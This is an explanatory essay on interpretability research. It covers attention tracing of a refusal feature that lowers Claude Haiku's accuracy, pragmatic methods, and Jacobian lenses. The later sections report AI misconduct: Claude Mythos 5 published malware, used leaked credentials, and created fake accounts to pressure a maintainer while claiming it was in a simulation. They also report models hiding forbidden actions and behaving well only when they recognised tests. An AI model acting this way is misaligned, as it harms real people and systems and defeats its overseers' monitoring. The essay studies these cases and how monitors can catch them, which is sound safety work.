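The researchers call this withholding, but random guessing would score about 50%. A model that recognised and avoided every right answer would score 0%. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether Haiku still had the answers, so the researchers looked at its internal computation.

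### Tracing through attention

Goel and colleagues split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features to find out why heads attended to one option and not the other. Anthropic's researchers had done the same for one head in the linebreaking study.

The score is the dot product of a query and a key, and each of these comes from a vector that is roughly a sum of features. We can therefore multiply out the product:

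*score ≈ sum over pairs of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × interaction)*

The interaction is a fixed number for each pair of features in each head. The pair raises the head's attention to the earlier position if the number is positive and lowers it if the number is negative. The result is approximate because a feature dictionary misses part of each vector.

The number of pairs stays manageable because few features are active at once. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trained separate dictionaries for queries and keys in GPT-2, with about 10 to 20 features active per token. With 15 active query features and 15 active key features, one attention score has 225 contributions.

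In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a "correct answer" feature is active on the right option. Another feature, at the position where Haiku has to answer, represents the need to choose an option. These features interact positively in certain attention heads, which the researchers call answer selection heads. The heads attend to the right option and move its letter to the position where Haiku answers.

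A harmful statement activates a second pair of features, with "harm detection" features on the earlier text and a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side. In ordinary conversations, the refusal feature is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. The pair interacts negatively, which reduces attention to whatever looks harmful.

Some invented scores show how this can change the answer:

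| Contribution to the score | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Need to answer × correct answer | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Refuse and redirect × harm detection | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A head turns scores into shares of attention by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With only the first row, the right option gets 88% of the attention that the two options share. With both rows it gets 43%, and the head passes on the wrong letter. To cause this, the refusal feature only has to penalise the right option more than the wrong one, which it presumably does because the right answer to a harmful question is usually the dangerous one.

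Goel and colleagues found that under harm pressure the two options received similar attention, with the wrong one often receiving slightly more. A score near 50% fits this pattern better than it fits a deliberate reversal.

### Other explanations

The "correct answer" feature became weaker overall, but it was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. This suggests that the harmful statement didn't change which option Haiku treated as true. If it had, the feature should have moved to the wrong option. The evidence depends on the researchers' label for the feature, although Haiku's perfect score on the plain questions makes the label plausible.

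The answer selection heads often attended more to the wrong option, which means much of the error arose before any later layer could have switched the letter from the right option to the wrong one.

Goel and colleagues found almost no interaction between the refusal feature and the "correct answer" feature, although it would have been natural for the first to act against the second directly. The interaction between the refusal feature and harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. If interactions follow a normal distribution, about 340 in every million random pairs would be at least as negative, and a large dictionary contains many millions of pairs, so many of them would have values this low. The result shows that the features could work this way, but confirming it requires an intervention.

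### Suppressing one feature

When the researchers steered the model against the refuse-and-redirect feature, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%. They then made the same change only in the queries of some middle-layer heads and got the same result.

The best evidence in the study is the narrower intervention, which changes only the attention heads' queries. A refusal feature could affect the output in other ways, such as by directly promoting the words of a refusal. The intervention leaves those routes unchanged, so the recovery must come through what the heads attend to. Attention also moved back to the right option, as the explanation predicts.

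The 93% may still overstate the feature's normal role. Each contribution is a product that includes the feature's activation, so pushing the refusal feature below zero turns its penalty on harmful-looking text into a bonus. In the invented example, reversing the activation would add 2.5 to the right option and only 0.2 to the wrong one. Setting the feature to zero would show how much accuracy returns from removing the penalty alone.

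Suppressing the refusal feature left about nine of the 129 questions wrong, and the "correct answer" feature favoured the wrong option on about the same number. It would also help to know whether these are the same questions. If they are, the suppression fixed every case in which Haiku still represented the right answer, and the other nine or so need a different explanation. If they aren't, the match is a coincidence and the mechanism is a less complete explanation than it appears.

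The study identifies the harm-detection side of the circuit much less well than the refusal side. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option didn't consistently restore the right answer, although it should under the simple account. Increasing it on the *wrong* option did raise accuracy to 81%, but only with changes at more layers, starting earlier. Goel and colleagues suggest that Haiku assesses harm through several features spread over many layers, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. They also found that the part of the activations their dictionary doesn't capture interacts with the refusal feature.

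### How far the explanation reaches

The base model, Haiku before it was trained as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. The later training must therefore have either created the mechanism or connected an existing one to this kind of question. Searching for the refusal feature's interactions in the base model would help show which, but Goel and colleagues leave the question open.

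The researchers also looked for the same mechanism elsewhere. When users describe symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, the model typically sends them to a doctor, and a feature for lists of symptoms also interacts negatively with refuse-and-redirect. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. These cases suggest the circuit isn't limited to multiple-choice questions, but the researchers give no success rate for changing the model's response in either case.

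Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and several simple tests would make it more convincing. One is to repeat the measurement on new questions, because the 93% comes from the same 129 questions on which the researchers studied the behaviour. Another is to use questions with four options, which would separate guessing from avoidance. A model that guessed would spread its errors evenly, while this mechanism should favour the option that looks least harmful. Anyone could also put the questions to an open-weight model and, if its accuracy fell too, look for the same pairs of features, though in a different dictionary.

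A comparison with a simpler method would be just as informative. Researchers could average the activations for the harmful and harmless versions of the questions separately, subtract the difference between the two averages, and see whether accuracy recovers by as much. If it did, they wouldn't need the circuit to fix the behaviour, though they might still want it to learn which heads to change and where else the same problem could appear.

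### Google DeepMind's case for simpler methods

Google DeepMind's large interpretability team soon afterwards made this preference for starting with methods that take little effort its policy. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead work on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and judge methods by how well they solved those problems.

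They call each such test a proxy task, because it stands in for a goal that researchers can't yet measure, such as controlling a future model. Examples include finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They recommend starting with prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only if these fail. They still welcome open-ended exploration, but aim to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that could confirm the findings.

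The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

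An intervention can also make a model behave worse simply by disrupting it. Nanda and colleagues say the hard part is checking that a behaviour depends on the model's awareness of being tested. Suppressing Haiku's refusal feature is easier to interpret in this respect, because a disrupted model would be unlikely to start getting 93% of the questions right.

The team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders came from similar comparisons. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct activations and how few features they use, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The researchers learned more from trying practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built from a few features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. Results on removing knowledge from models were also poor.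 The autoencoders did help find things that nobody had thought to look for, such as features that represent whether a model knows about a person or place.

Nanda and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that complete reverse-engineering is close. Dictionaries still miss part of the activations, and this error shows no sign of going away. When researchers remove a component, other components compensate, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small, which makes the results of an intervention hard to interpret. Models also now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns, so the behaviour to be explained is no longer a single token.

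These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but the first two matter less when explaining one narrow behaviour. Goel and colleagues' dictionary also missed part of the activations, but they could still change most of Haiku's answers. The length of modern tasks is a bigger problem for circuit work, because a circuit for one choice between A and B gives little idea of how to explain a decision that a model reached over several hours.

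### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had done more than any other company to trace circuits in production models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the company's team had also changed direction substantially over the past year. The team had focused mainly on a long-term plan to decompose models into interpretable parts and describe how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

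Reading what models write may become a less reliable way to monitor them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models leave more of their important computation unwritten, monitors will need to read activations too.

The other reason is that models have caused real incidents. Lindsey mentions models attacking real people and computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act, and the company has to explain the answers to the public.

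Both reasons are practical. A company with a misbehaving model needs some answer quickly, and detailed circuits take a lot of researchers' time. Neither reason implies that circuits are the wrong kind of explanation. The team also still does basic research on how models reason and generalise, at more than one level of detail.

### The Jacobian lens

A faster way to examine a model is to ask which words its activations are leading towards. The simplest version is the logit lens. As *J-Space* explains, it takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and converts it straight into scores for words, as if all the later layers added nothing:

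*logit lens = output matrix × rescaled activation*

This works poorly if later layers would have changed the activation a good deal. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, allows for the average effect of those layers:

*Jacobian lens = output matrix × rescaled (average Jacobian × activation)*

The Jacobian describes how a small change at the chosen layer affects the activations near the end of the model. Researchers average it over many positions in many texts, which gives one matrix for each layer.

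Suppose a model's residual stream has only two numbers. The output matrix reads the first as the score for "Rome" and the second as the score for "Paris". At a middle layer, the activation is (2, 1), so the logit lens gives "Rome". But suppose the later layers, on average, shrink the first number to a fifth of its size and also add half of its original value to the second. The activation becomes (0.4, 2), and the Jacobian lens gives "Paris". (The example leaves out the rescaling.)

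The reading can be a word other than the next one. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares part of a model's activity to the thoughts that people can report, as opposed to the brain activity they are unaware of. In the Dallas example, an ideal reading would include "Texas" before the model answered "Austin".

The Jacobian lens should be easier to reproduce than a sparse autoencoder, which can learn different features when it starts from different random numbers. The lens is an average, so two teams that use the same model and enough of the same text should get nearly the same matrix. *JLence* rebuilt the method from its written description and ran it on four Qwen and Gemma models on a laptop-class Apple chip. Its calculated Jacobians agreed to within about 1% to 2% with direct measurements of the effects of small changes. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*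 supplies ready-made lenses for eight models, so researchers don't have to recalculate them.

Even an accurate average can describe a particular activation poorly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some positions contribute very noisy values that distort the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how to weight them. In practice, the weighting mostly excludes clusters that give bad readings. On their tests, the J++ lens identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

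Even a perfect lens would give less information than a circuit. It could show that "Texas" is present without showing which heads or neurons put it there, or whether the answer depends on it. It could also report concepts only as words in the model's vocabulary. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, praised the research but expected the lens to be a useful, limited tool for investigating real behaviour, for example by generating hypotheses. Someone who sees "simulation" in a reading should therefore change the activation or the prompt before concluding that the concept affected what the model did.

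### Investigating a real attack

In September 2026, Anthropic's alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents described how several Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a simulated target. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

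In the incident that most concerned the company, Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model then used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that it believed it was in a simulation.

Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. Its July report said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims from the model's own statements. Several kinds of evidence went into the new assessment:

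| Evidence | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | It repeatedly called the environment a simulation, but sometimes noted that its next step would work either way |
| Fresh copies of the model, shown single results without the earlier context | They were much more likely to read the results as coming from a real system |
| Reruns from chosen points, with the evidence edited | Clearer signs of reality made it acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and only unambiguous proof stopped it |
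| Follow-up questions | Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted more when told that no outside observer would see them |
| Activations | They weakly suggested that some of its statements conflicted with its internal state or were more confident than it |

The reruns apply the logic of activation patching to text. The investigators changed one part of the transcript, kept the rest, and measured whether the model's action changed. They did not need to identify any features or heads, and the results are direct evidence of what the model would do.

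The activations are the most direct evidence of what Mythos 5 represented at the time, but Anthropic calls this evidence weak. The fresh copies help to check it because they show that the results looked real to the same model without the preceding context. They can't show that the model represented the results as real during the attack, since many hours of earlier work might have changed how it read them. The finding of biased reasoning doesn't depend on the internal evidence, but a claim that the model knowingly wrote something false would need much stronger internal evidence.

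The reruns also showed that one transcript can be misleading. In another incident, an internal research model eventually realised that its target was real and stopped. When the investigators reran it from earlier points, it kept attacking on most attempts, so its decision to stop may have been luck. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Adding clues that it did not have permission made it attack much less often. A rule about checking permission might therefore help with Opus 4.7, while clearer signs that the target is real would do little for Mythos 5.

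Anthropic did not find a root cause in training. It found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments designed for alignment reduced the behaviour on a separate test. This result is useful for building the next model but doesn't show what caused the behaviour in this one.

The investigation also supports Lindsey's concern about written reasoning. New monitors that read the reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they too treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught these behaviours. A monitor that reads activations might have caught the contradiction, but because the internal evidence was so weak, it could also have raised many false alarms.

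Outsiders can check part of this work. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to more transcripts and to its staff. Two teams investigated a separate incident from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) published its own analysis on the same day. Because both teams worked from the same runs, they can at least check whether their explanations agree, a check most published circuits have not had.

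### The case for detailed circuit work

Nanda and colleagues call trying to reverse-engineer models one bet among several, and want to judge it by its practical results. They don't argue that researchers should stop, so the disagreement is mostly about how much effort the work deserves and how soon it should produce those results.

One commenter on their post objected that important discoveries are very hard to justify in advance. Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before developing it, and a rule that research must pay off within ten years would have discouraged him from trying. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these can reduce the risks from AI considerably. Both points can be true, but how much each matters depends on a group's deadlines. A company that has to decide next month whether to release a model can't wait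 for a theory, while a university group has less reason to follow that timetable.

Cammarata argues more specifically that if models' own neurons are mostly readable, the difficulties with learned dictionaries are weak evidence about the prospects for circuits, because researchers could study the network directly and use AI agents to run the experiments. Evidence from the past few years would then mostly count against learned dictionaries. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. That interest isn't evidence that neurons are mostly readable, and the large number of neurons behind a single prediction remains a problem for the hypothesis.

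Circuits can also improve the simpler methods. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. Researchers can use known circuits to test a lens, too. If they have established by intervention that a model goes through "Texas" to reach "Austin", they can check whether the lens finds "Texas" at the right layers, and how often it reports a state the model never used.

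When investigating an incident, it makes sense to use reruns before circuits, because reruns can narrow a transcript of many hours to the few steps where the model changes course. Researchers could then trace the attention scores and features at those steps, much as Goel and colleagues did for a choice between two letters. They could test whether those features caused the behaviour by suppressing them in fresh reruns. If the model then stopped attacking on most attempts, without becoming worse at ordinary security work, the company would have a specific cause to look for in its next model.
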